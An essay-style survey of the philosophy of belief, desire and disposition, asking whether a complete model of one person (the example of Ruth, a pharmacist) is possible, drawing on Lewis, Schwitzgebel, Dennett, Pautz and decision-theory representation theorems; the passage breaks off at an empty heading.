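# Whether a complete model of a person's beliefs, values and dispositions is possible, and what it would enable

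## What a complete model of a person would have to contain

A model of a person is any representation, from a page of notes to a running computer simulation, that someone uses to say what a particular person thinks, wants or would do. Biographers and advertisers use partial models. Philosophers have asked whether the idea of a complete one is coherent, chiefly because they disagree about what it is to have a belief. AI researchers approach the question practically through digital twins, which are AI models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. The answer matters outside both fields because anyone with a complete model of another person might be able to help that person unusually well, or manipulate them.

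Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist in Leeds, has until Friday to decide whether to take a better-paid job with a firm in Bristol. What would a model have to contain to forecast her answer correctly and explain it?

### What lies behind one refusal

A complete model of a person, say Ruth, would have to include some of her beliefs. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines believing something as regarding it as true. Ruth believes that Bristol is about four hours away by train and that her father's eyesight is failing. Most of the time she isn't thinking about either, but she still has these beliefs, even while she sleeps, and they come to mind when they are relevant.

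Ruth also holds her beliefs with more or less confidence. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the usual way to measure a credence is by bets. If Ruth would pay at most 75 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the Bristol firm is still trading in two years, her credence that it will be is 0.75. A person may believe one claim but not another, even though their credence in the second is higher. Someone with a ticket in a large lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, while flatly believing things they are less sure of, such as that their son is at school. A model that contained only credences might therefore leave out which questions Ruth regards as settled.

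The model would also have to contain what Ruth wants. She wants some things as a means to others, such as the higher salary, which would pay off a loan. Her values are the things she wants at least partly for their own sake, such as her father's welfare. A person's choices may not reflect their values. Ruth might stay in Leeds out of habit, without caring about the city at all.

A disposition is a readiness to act, think or feel in a certain way if certain conditions hold. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, Ruth may be disposed to move at once if her sister came back to live near their father, though her sister never does.

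These ingredients are hard to derive from one another because they are partly defined in terms of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory of desire, on which wanting something means being ready to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This definition of wanting depends on belief, and definitions of belief in terms of behaviour depend on wanting. For example, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off rain and would rather stay dry.

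*Desire Beyond Belief* explains that decision theory represents a rational agent's beliefs by a probability function and her desires by a value function. Let *p* be Ruth's credence that the firm will last, *g* the value to her of a lasting job there, and *l* what she would lose by living far from her father, whether or not the firm lasts. If a job that collapses is worth nothing to her, she accepts the offer if *p* × *g* is greater than *l*.

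When *g* is 10, Ruth might refuse for either of two reasons, and an observer would see the same choice. If she doubts the firm (*p* = 0.5) and puts the loss at 6, her expected gain is only 5. If she trusts the firm (*p* = 0.8) but puts the loss at 9, her expected gain is 8, which is still too low. Now the firm opens its books, and her credence rises to 0.85 in both cases, which raises her expected gain to 8.5. She changes her mind if she puts the loss at 6, but stays in Leeds if she puts it at 9. An observer who had guessed the wrong explanation would have predicted her first choice correctly and her second incorrectly. More observations help only up to a point, because multiplying both *g* and *l* by ten would leave every choice in the example unchanged.

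A modeller cannot simply assume that a person's values can be inferred from her beliefs about what is good. The philosopher David Lewis examined a precise version of this idea, that a rational person is motivated to bring something about to the extent that she believes it good. He showed that it produces inconsistencies within a standard form of decision theory, because the rules for revising beliefs differ from the rules for revising desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have defended reworded versions.

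The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the categories are so separate. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), he describes a nineteen-year-old neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived that way, he believed that the truck mattered more than college, wanted it more and valued it more. Schwitzgebel thinks these are largely overlapping patterns of action, feeling and thought, which the mind does not store separately. If he is right, a model of Ruth needs no separate compartments for belief and value. It still needs much more than her one refusal, because the pattern shows only across many situations.

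### Four kinds of completeness

"Complete" can mean four different things when applied to a model of a person. A model is predictively complete if it gives the person's response, or its exact probability, for every situation they could meet. It is interpretively complete if it states, in terms people can read, everything the person believes and values, and how strongly. It is causally complete if it reproduces the processes in the person that produce their behaviour, and experientially complete if it captures what the person's experiences are like for them.

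Suppose a program could take a description of any situation and return the correct probability of each thing Ruth might do in it. Its owner could learn that she will refuse a job offer on Friday and how large a salary would have changed her answer, but these predictions don't include her reason for refusing, which is her father. The owner could ask the program what Ruth would say if someone asked her reasons, but people do not always give their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. The owner might work out Ruth's views from thousands of such queries, including what she would say to a friend she trusted. One of the main disputes in the philosophy of mind is whether even all of these queries together would settle what she believes.

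A perfect forecaster also need not work the way Ruth does. The same entry introduces Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every respect like a normal human being, though nobody knows what goes on inside his head. A forecasting program could likewise match Ruth's outward responses using entirely different machinery.

A copy of her brain would have the opposite strengths. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, would give its owner a huge set of changing numbers but no sentence about Bristol. The owner could question the copy, but would have as much reason to doubt its candour as Ruth's. Causal completeness makes predictive completeness achievable, because the owner can run the copy through one situation after another. But if chance plays a part in what Ruth does, each run gives only one possible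 answer, and the owner would need many runs to estimate the probability.

A full and legible account of Ruth's beliefs and values would not always predict what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a parent who is sleepy or low can be less ready to act for a child's welfare while caring for the child no less. Some behaviour does not come from what a person wants at all. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may, out of nerves, serve that way, even though he does not want to double-fault. Similarly, if Ruth freezes on the telephone on Friday and says "no" in a panic, a list of her values will not have predicted it.

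Experience is the hardest of the four to place. Schwitzgebel holds that wanting something consists partly in dispositions to feel. A parent who wants a daughter to do well at school, for example, would feel disappointed if she failed. On this view, an interpretively complete model would have to record that Ruth would be homesick in Bristol, but that record would not capture what her homesickness is like. Galen Strawson, who bases desire on pleasure and displeasure, argued that one can conceive of beings who feel both but have no capacity to act. A predictively complete model of such a being's behaviour would only have to state that it never acts, and would omit everything it wants.

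### Moment, detail and surroundings

Anyone who builds a model of Ruth has to decide what period it covers. On Tuesday night, after a row with her landlord, she wants to leave Leeds, but over the past five years she has wanted to stay. Schwitzgebel places wanting a beer now and wanting a fridge generally stocked with beer on one spectrum, separated by how long the pattern of dispositions lasts. A perfect model of Ruth's dispositions on Tuesday could be useless by Friday. Testing a disposition may also change it. Ruth may be unwilling to leave until someone makes her a real offer, and the offer itself may make her willing. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" when the conditions that would test it also create or remove it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he met it, and notes that in a finkish case the meeting might change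 his dispositions or the disc's.

Anyone building a complete model of a person would also have to decide how much detail to include. *The Foundations of Psychology* (Doyle, 1991) treats minds as theories realised in physical things, and one person's psychology as a more detailed version of general human psychology, so removing enough detail from a theory of one person leaves the general theory. The level of detail could therefore fall anywhere between general claims such as "people mind leaving their parents" and one person's every passing opinion.

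A list of every individual belief a person holds would be infinite. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. A common reply is that people store a few beliefs explicitly and hold the rest implicitly, meaning that they could quickly derive them. But quickness is a matter of degree, so "everything Ruth believes" has no precise boundary. Schwitzgebel similarly says that there is no fact about exactly how many desires a person has. An interpretively complete model would have to be more compact than an inventory. It might be a set of core statements with rules for deriving others, or something closer to a map, on which moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else.

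The model must also record how Ruth thinks of the people and things she has beliefs about. Suppose she has heard that the firm's director is a bully, and does not know that the director is the woman she liked so much at a conference last year. She would say no if asked whether she would work for the director, but yes if asked the same question about the woman in a photograph of the director. W. V. O. Quine made this point in 1956 with the example of Ralph, who thinks a man in a trenchcoat is a spy but would deny that the mayor is one, because he does not know they are the same man. If the model recorded only which person each of Ruth's opinions was about, and not the description by which she thinks of that person, it would wrongly show her as contradicting herself, when she just doesn't know that the two descriptions fit the same woman.

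The last choice is whether to include Ruth's surroundings in the model. A fragile glass in a well-packed box will not break if someone knocks the box. Many philosophers say the glass is still disposed to break, but the packing blocks the process. Others reply that a packed glass is disposed to break only if struck without its packing. Ruth may likewise be inclined to accept an offer that requires moving, but live with a partner who would talk her out of any move. A model of Ruth alone and a model of Ruth in her household would give different forecasts, each correct under its own conditions.

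Ruth's surroundings may also help determine what she believes. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth in 1750, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which no test of the time could detect. Its inhabitants match ours molecule for molecule, apart from the water in their bodies. Yet their beliefs seem to be about their liquid, and ours about water. Externalists, who accept this conclusion, would say that a model of only what is in Ruth's head leaves out part of what she believes. Internalists hold that an exact duplicate of her brain, kept alive in a vat and given the same stimulation, would share all her beliefs.

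### Three senses of "possible"

A complete model is possible in principle if there are facts for it to represent and nothing rules out representing all of them. It is possible to build if people could construct it with the instruments and computing power they might one day have. It is possible to learn from available data if existing records about the person, such as messages or survey answers, are enough to work it out.

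A complete model could be possible in the first sense without being possible in the other two. Doyle argues that theories of mind are worth studying even if no physical system could realise them, and compares them to the ideal of a weightlifter who can lift any barbell, which is clear even though physics forbids it. A model could also be buildable but not learnable from the available records. For example, an American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice but never do anything that shows it. A future brain scan might reveal that belief even though an archive of the person's emails would not.

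According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that there is no fact about what a speaker's sentences mean beyond what observable behaviour settles, and that rival translations can fit all of that behaviour. If he was right, and two readings of Ruth fit everything she would ever do or say, more data would not help us choose between them, because there would be no further fact to discover.

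### The main positions

Lewis thought that the physical facts about a person, together with general principles for interpreting people, largely determine what that person believes, wants and means. For Schwitzgebel, and in a different way for Daniel Dennett, having beliefs and desires consists in showing the right patterns, so a model that fully captured those patterns would leave out no hidden beliefs. Quine and Donald Davidson held that several incompatible interpretations of one person can be equally good. Paul Churchland expected a mature neuroscience to do without beliefs, in which case a complete model would not mention them. Advocates of brain emulation propose copying the brain first and interpreting it later.

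People also disagree about what a model would let its holder do. Some argue that a holder who can predict a person's response to every situation can search for the situation that produces the response the holder wants. Some critics answer that a person who learns of a prediction can defy it, and others that detailed knowledge of individuals adds less to persuasion than people fear.

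## Deriving beliefs and desires from the physical facts

An observer who saw only Ruth's refusal of the Bristol job could not tell which of the two possible explanations was right. An observer who knew the state and history of every particle in her body might be able to. Lewis (1974) assumed in *Radical Interpretation* that physical facts determine what a person believes and wants, to the extent that anything does. If he was right, there are facts about beliefs and desires for an interpretively complete model to represent, and someone who knew enough physics could in principle work them out.

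### Knowing Karl as a physical system

Lewis imagines that we know everything physical about an ordinary man called Karl and nothing else about him. He calls this knowledge P. It covers how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his past, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. P doesn't include what Karl thinks, wants or means.

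Lewis wants to use P, the physical facts about Karl, to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as we would state them, each with a strength and a time. He also wants to work out what Karl's sentences mean and how Karl would state his beliefs and desires himself. These are separate tasks because we can't assume at the start that Karl speaks English. Lewis's sample sentence, "ownsnay isyay itewhay", is only a noise until someone interprets it. Philosophers use the term "radical interpretation" for the problem of working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts stated without mentioning any of them.

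Lewis imagined an investigator who knows all of P because he wanted to ask which facts about Karl make it true that Karl believes what he does. He wasn't proposing a practical method, and no real investigator could carry it out. He assumes that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. He calls this a minimal materialism, partly because P may include the physics of astral bodies if any exist.

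*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) reconstructs the argument for this position from Lewis's papers and letters. People understand words like "belief" and "thirst" through a shared everyday theory of how minds work. Suppose this theory consisted of only three claims. Going without water makes people thirsty. When light from a glass of water enters people's eyes, it makes them believe there is water in front of them. People who are thirsty and have this belief reach for the glass and drink.

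Removing the two mental words leaves a description of two unnamed states. Lack of water causes one, light from the glass causes the other, and together they cause drinking. Someone who knew P could search human brains for a pair of states that fit this description. Whichever state fits the first part is thirst, and whichever fits the second is the belief about water. If nothing fits exactly, the words refer to the states that come closest, provided they come close enough. The procedure is the same for the real everyday theory, which is far longer and which people know roughly as they know the grammar of their own language, without being able to recite it. Anyone who denies that beliefs and desires can be derived this way has to say what thirst is beyond a state with these causes and effects.

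### The principles for interpreting Karl

Lewis condenses the everyday theory into six principles, two of which matter most. The Principle of Charity is that we should represent Karl as believing and wanting what we think he ought to. Lewis's version allows for Karl's different life, unlike a cruder version that would give him our beliefs wherever possible. We look for one way of learning from experience that would lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs given his. If a man has seen only white swans, we should therefore represent him as believing, falsely, that all swans are white. Similarly, we look for one set of basic values that would produce both our desires and Karl's, given our different beliefs. The match is only approximate, because upbringing can also change what a person values, for example by teaching Karl to like raw eel.

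The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, then raising it should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done. Expected utility is calculated like Ruth's expected gain, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by Karl's credence in it and adding up the results. The interpreter has to start from bare movements. P records the path of Karl's fingers across a piece of paper, but not that he is signing a cheque, because that depends partly on what he intends.

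The other four principles concern language:

- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truly and expect the same of each other. If "ionlay" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and should believe there is a lion when he hears it.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should generate the meanings of all his sentences.
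- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, unless he has a reason to lie or keep a secret.
- The Triangle Principle: Karl should hold a belief equally strongly whether we state it in his language or in ours.

Lewis favours solving for Karl's beliefs and desires first, using charity and rationalization. At this stage Karl's speech is just more behaviour to explain. The interpreter then looks for meanings that satisfy truthfulness and generativity, and finally uses them to restate Karl's attitudes in his own words. By then the manifestation principle should hold automatically. Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) describes an interpreter who solves for beliefs and meanings together. Lewis thought this approach put too much weight on speech and too little on the beliefs people show by what they do.

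Lewis accepted that two different interpretations of Karl could sometimes do equally well. Two grammars might assign the same meanings to all of Karl's sentences while dividing them up differently. And when no interpretation satisfies every principle, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But Lewis denied that two interpretations with different beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is a weak point in his account because it lets him treat any counterexample as a reason to look for another principle.

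### Why Karl's brain is not enough

In postscripts to the paper, published in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, being in a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stopped this state from having its usual effects, someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to connect the state with the number. But we would still say that the number is in the register, because of the state's role in calculators of this kind.

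Karl might likewise want fame because he is in the state that normally makes humans seek it, even if that state has unusual effects in him. Lewis therefore wants a general scheme that derives any person's attitudes from their physical state at a given moment. The correct scheme is the one that best satisfies the principles for all humans at all times, both as they are and as they would have been in other circumstances. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes disagree about him.

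A perfect scan of Ruth's brain and a record of her whole life might therefore not be enough to model her, because whether one of her brain states counts as a particular belief or desire could depend on what that state does in other people. Lewis allows for an exception. If human brains differ enough from one another, Ruth's kind might contain only Ruth and the ways she might have been.

In the postscripts, Lewis also takes the internalist side in the dispute over Putnam's duplicate planet. Pierre, for example, believes from hearsay that a city called "Londres" is pretty. Lewis's interpretation includes that belief but not the fact that the city is London, because that fact depends on Pierre's surroundings. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and well-developed internalist one he knows of.

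### From preferences to credences

A representation theorem seems to offer a more exact way to derive beliefs from behaviour. It is a proof that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign the person credences and utilities so that they always prefer the option with the higher expected utility. One typical condition is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. In the strongest theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, only one set of credences fits the preferences. The utilities are unique except that the theorist can choose the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale.

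Suppose a prize is worth 1 to Karl and no prize is worth 0. If he is indifferent between a bicycle and a 0.6 chance of the prize, the bicycle is worth 0.6 to him. Suppose he is also indifferent between a ticket that wins the prize if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that gives a 0.3 chance of the same prize whatever the weather. If his credence that it will rain is *r*, the rain ticket is worth *r* × 1 to him and the chance ticket is worth 0.3 × 1, so *r* = 0.3.

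This calculation assumes that the prize is worth the same to Karl in any weather. But suppose the prize is an umbrella, which is worth 2 to him if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. The rain ticket is now worth 2*r*. The chance ticket can pay out in either weather, so it is worth 0.3 × (2*r* + (1 − *r*)), or 0.3 × (1 + *r*). Since Karl is indifferent between the tickets, 2*r* = 0.3 + 0.3*r*, and *r* = 3/17, or about 0.18. The same choice therefore fits two different opinions about the weather.

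Offering Karl more tickets for the same prize would not help us choose between the two interpretations. His choices depend only on his credence in each kind of weather multiplied by the prize's value in that weather. These products are 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather on the first interpretation, and 6/17 and 14/17 on the second. The ratio is the same, so both interpretations predict the same choices.

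Watching how Karl responds to new evidence wouldn't help either. Suppose he sees a dark sky, and thinks such a sky is twice as likely if rain is coming than if it isn't. His credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 6/13 on the first interpretation, and from 3/17 to 0.3 on the second. On both, he would now exchange the rain ticket for a 6/13 chance of the prize. An interpreter following Lewis's order couldn't settle the matter by asking Karl, because the interpreter doesn't yet know what Karl's words mean.

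### Can the theorems carry the argument?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that no existing theorem solves this problem for Lewis. They assume that there is a fact about what a person believes, and ask whether an interpreter who knew only the physical facts could discover it. Every theorem they examine fails in at least one of three ways: it does not settle what the person believes, it applies to no real person, or it relies on information that the interpreter could not have.

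Lewis's paper refers to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, whose representation theorem does not derive a unique set of beliefs from a person's preferences. For example, a woman who hopes for a successful career might consider two claims. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career. The other is the same, but with Copenhagen in place of London. She is presumably more confident of one than of the other. But if she finds both claims reasonably likely and welcome, some degrees of belief that fit all her preferences rank the London claim higher, and others rank the Copenhagen claim higher. Her preferences would determine a unique ranking if, for anything she can consider, there were something she would like more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like this.

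Savage's theorem yields unique credences only for someone who has preferences about impossible acts. For every outcome, the person's preferences must cover an act that produces it however the world turns out. Even a weakened version of this condition is too strong. Someone who thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone would need a preference about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and no interpreter could offer anyone a choice involving such an act.

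Other theorists remove the ambiguity by adding information. James Joyce adds facts about which claims a person is more confident of, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, a dinner guest might prefer to learn "if there is chicken, there will be white wine" than "if there is beef, there will be beer." An interpreter can offer the guest chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meal would reveal this preference.

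Elliott replies that Lewis never needed a representation theorem. The everyday theory of mind doesn't include the claim that preferences determine beliefs, and Lewis never made that claim. Elliott adds that even preferences are hard to infer from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist move, and would least like to stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might take away the option of changing lanes. But if Karl finds that he can't change lanes, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. His choice would then reflect a new belief rather than his original preference.

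According to Elliott, Lewis's interpreter also considers how Karl would behave after any course of experience. Karl may be afraid of clowns, for example, even if he never meets one. This is much richer evidence than choices between tickets, though the dark sky example shows that it can still leave a tie between interpretations. Lewis expected such ties. He later wrote that the causes and effects of Karl's states would leave their content badly underdetermined, and he added limits on what people can reasonably be thought to believe and want. For example, wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake would make no sense to us.

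These limits can help with the rain example. If Karl lives where it rains on three days in ten, and the prize is cash, then a credence of 0.3 is the more reasonable interpretation. If the prize is an umbrella and he has seen good evidence that tomorrow will be dry, a credence of 3/17 may be more reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this reply and object that the interpreter would first have to know how Karl understood his evidence and what he believed before he had any, neither of which can be learned from his choices. Elliott answers that the interpreter doesn't need to know these things first. Lewis defines experiences, beliefs and desires together, so the interpreter can test complete interpretations against all the physical facts at once, much as one solves simultaneous equations.

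Elliott seems right about this, and about what Lewis claimed. But simultaneous equations can have many solutions, and neither Lewis nor Elliott has shown that these have only one. Lewis only sketched the limits on reasonable belief and desire, and interpreters with different values may disagree about what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's argument is strongest against the idea that choices alone determine beliefs. It does not rule out that the whole physical record, interpreted using a good theory of human beings, would determine them.

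So a model that predicted every choice Ruth would make might still not settle what her credences are. Anyone using it to work them out would also need to know what she had seen and learned, and what people generally conclude from such evidence. Lewis required people to be only roughly rational. This is more realistic, but it adds the difficulty that a strange choice may come from a strange desire or from a mistake. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have studied this difficulty formally. Elliott reports that Lewis came to think *Radical Interpretation* "too behaviouristic", since he believed attitudes were inner states that cause behaviour.

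### Whether experience belongs among the data

In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) argues that an account of belief has to include facts about conscious experience, and that these don't reduce to the facts in P. He imagines a planet where every object is black or white on the outside. Each black object has a red object sealed inside it, and each white object has a green one. A fast chemical process maintains this pairing. Karl, whose species evolved there, is looking at a black object. Pautz asks whether it looks black or red to him.

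On one popular theory, seeing a colour is having a brain state whose function is to track that colour. But Karl's brain state tracks both the black surface and the red interior, so the theory seems to leave it indeterminate which colour he experiences. Pautz thinks this is incoherent because the character of an experience can't be so radically indeterminate, even if the meaning of a word may be. A defender could specify a kind of tracking that picks out only the surface. Pautz replies that a barely different kind would pick out only the interior, and that identifying experience with either one would be arbitrary.

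Pautz also argues that beliefs depend on experience. In his example, Karl is a starving prehistoric man, without language, who is devouring ice cream for the first time. Some philosophers think that to have a belief is to have a sentence in an inner code stored in the right part of the brain. Their theory implies that if the sentence stored there meant for ten seconds that the ice cream is disgusting, Karl would secretly believe this, even if his experiences and behaviour stayed the same. Pautz finds this absurd, and concludes that a person's beliefs can't change radically unless their experiences or their dispositions to act change too.

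The ice cream case is a weak objection to Lewis. A state that keeps Karl eating eagerly has the typical effects of believing that the food is good, so Lewis's principles would favour that interpretation too. The black-and-white planet is a stronger objection. On Elliott's reading, Lewis defines an experience partly by its effects, so a state counts as seeing something round only if it also leads to the right beliefs and behaviour. But the colours on Pautz's planet always go together, so Karl's behaviour might fit either interpretation.

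Pautz keeps a version of Lewis's approach for beliefs and desires, with experiences as part of the starting point. He thinks brain states give rise to experiences, but leaves open whether this connection is necessary or just a law of nature. If it is necessary, P still determines everything about Karl, though everyday psychology does not supply the principles an interpreter would need to link brain states to experiences. If it is only a law of nature, a physical duplicate of Karl in a world with different laws could have different experiences and perhaps different beliefs, so Lewis's starting assumption would be false.

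Even if we knew everything Karl had experienced, we would not know what he thought about the rain. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note, the interpreter would at most have Karl's evidence. She could learn that he had seen a dark sky, but not whether his credence in rain had been 0.3 or 3/17 before he looked up.

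## Beliefs as dispositions and patterns of behaviour

Lewis's interpreter looks for the inner states that cause Karl's behaviour. Some philosophers think this search is unnecessary, because believing or valuing something consists in being ready to act, think and feel in certain ways. If they are right, a complete model of Ruth could specify what she would do, think and feel in every situation she could meet, without listing sentences stored in her head.

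### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Gilbert Ryle gave an early version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). For Ryle, a skater's belief that the ice is dangerously thin consists in being prone to say so without hesitation and to object when others deny it. It also consists in being prone to move warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other people.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel turns this into a general account. People associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. They will also feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house. On this account, a person has the belief if their dispositions match the cluster closely enough. In a 2013 chapter, *A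 dispositional approach to attitudes*, Schwitzgebel extends the account to desires, hopes and fears, so Ruth's concern for her father would also be a pattern of dispositions.

How close a match has to be depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Saying that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 is fair if the question is how she will do in a quiz on dates, but misleading if the question is whether she understands what happened.

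No single disposition is necessary for belief. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that a person can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is true. This is a problem for anyone who defines belief by that disposition alone, but Schwitzgebel's account allows for it.

Roderick Chisholm objected to earlier accounts of this kind because the behaviour that goes with one belief depends on the person's other beliefs and desires, as in the umbrella example. Schwitzgebel accepts this, because he isn't trying to replace mental terms with non-mental ones. His account therefore can't do what Lewis wanted. A map with entries such as "feels surprised" and "concludes that there is beer in the house" already describes Ruth in mental terms, so someone starting from the physical facts would still have to work out which of her states were surprise.

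### When neither yes nor no is right

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) discusses Juliet, one of Schwitzgebel's examples. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and forcefully. Yet most of her spontaneous reactions are racist, and so are her judgments of particular people. When she helps to choose a new office manager, the black applicants don't seem the most capable to her, even if they are.

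Suppose Juliet argues sincerely and without doubt that all races are equally intelligent, but when she sits on a hiring panel, the white applicant simply seems better to her. A modeller who records that she believes in equal intelligence will wrongly expect her to judge the applicants fairly. If he records that she doesn't, he will wrongly expect her to hesitate or lie when she argues for equality. A credence of 0.6 is no better, because it would lead him to expect mild doubt on both occasions.

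He might enter "believes both". But this would apply equally well to a man who argues for racial differences in intelligence and yet treats everyone he meets as equally able. Anyone choosing a hiring panel would want to know which of the two they were dealing with. A fuller entry for Juliet would give the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Juliet's response |
|---|---|
| Someone denies racial equality in a discussion | She argues for it confidently and means what she says |
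| She compares applicants by her impression of them | She underrates the black applicants |
| She scores applicants against a written checklist | She rates them fairly |
| A colleague shows her the pattern in her past ratings | She is upset, and is more careful for a few weeks |

The last two rows are invented, and a modeller would have to find out whether they were true of her. They would also be the most useful rows to an employer.

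Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all of Juliet's dispositions, there is nothing further to find out about what she really believes. He says the same about Geraldine, who sincerely denies to a friend that her son smokes marijuana, but sees through the boy's denials when he comes home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes. Saying that her belief changes with the situation wouldn't tell us what she believes in the afternoon, when she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son.

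Many philosophers reject this and think that to believe something is to have a representation of it that plays the right causal role in the mind. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) describes the dispute as one between "superficial" accounts, which identify belief with a pattern, and "deep" accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. On a deep account, Juliet could have one stored belief, in equality, while separate associations produce her reactions. Schwitzgebel replies in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that such theories assume too much about how the mind is built.

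A forecaster could leave this dispute open more easily than someone who wanted to help Juliet. If her reactions come from separate associations, more arguments for equality probably won't change them. A complete map would include her response to every possible remedy, but not why one worked and another failed.

### What the Martians miss

Daniel Dennett also identifies beliefs with patterns, but he starts from prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional strategy, in which we treat someone as a rational agent and work out what she ought to believe, given what she has been in a position to learn. We then work out what she ought to want, and predict that she will do whatever would best serve those wants if her beliefs were true. Dennett holds that anything has beliefs if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour in this way. A lectern doesn't qualify, because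 we can already predict that it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

Dennett takes up an objection from Robert Nozick, who supposes there are Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles, and never need to think of us as believing anything. Nozick asks whether we are then believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

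Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

In a second example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen. They both hear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks that person to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of physical events, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. Since the human knows nothing about the braking,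 his success looks like magic to the Martian.

Leaving chance aside, Martians like these would have a predictively complete model of Ruth. They could calculate the sounds she would make if the Bristol firm telephoned and the marks she would make if it wrote, but they would not notice that both were refusals of the same job. Their predictions alone would not give them an interpretation, though Dennett thinks they would have all the facts they needed for one. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, raises the opposite worry, that something could show the pattern without having a mind.

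In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with each row alternating ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If a printing fault has changed ten of the dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which is enough to identify any one dot, so the exceptions take about 100 bits and the whole message is still far shorter than 900.

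He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange roughly ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knew only the rule could calculate every future state of the grid exactly without realising that it was playing chess. An observer who did realise this could often guess the next move in her head. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine.

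Dennett thinks that describing people in terms of beliefs involves the same tradeoff, saving an enormous amount of work but introducing some errors. He also accepts that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and that two different descriptions of one person may compress their behaviour equally well. Therefore, no statement of Ruth's beliefs, however good, would predict everything she does.

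### Beliefs nobody has stored

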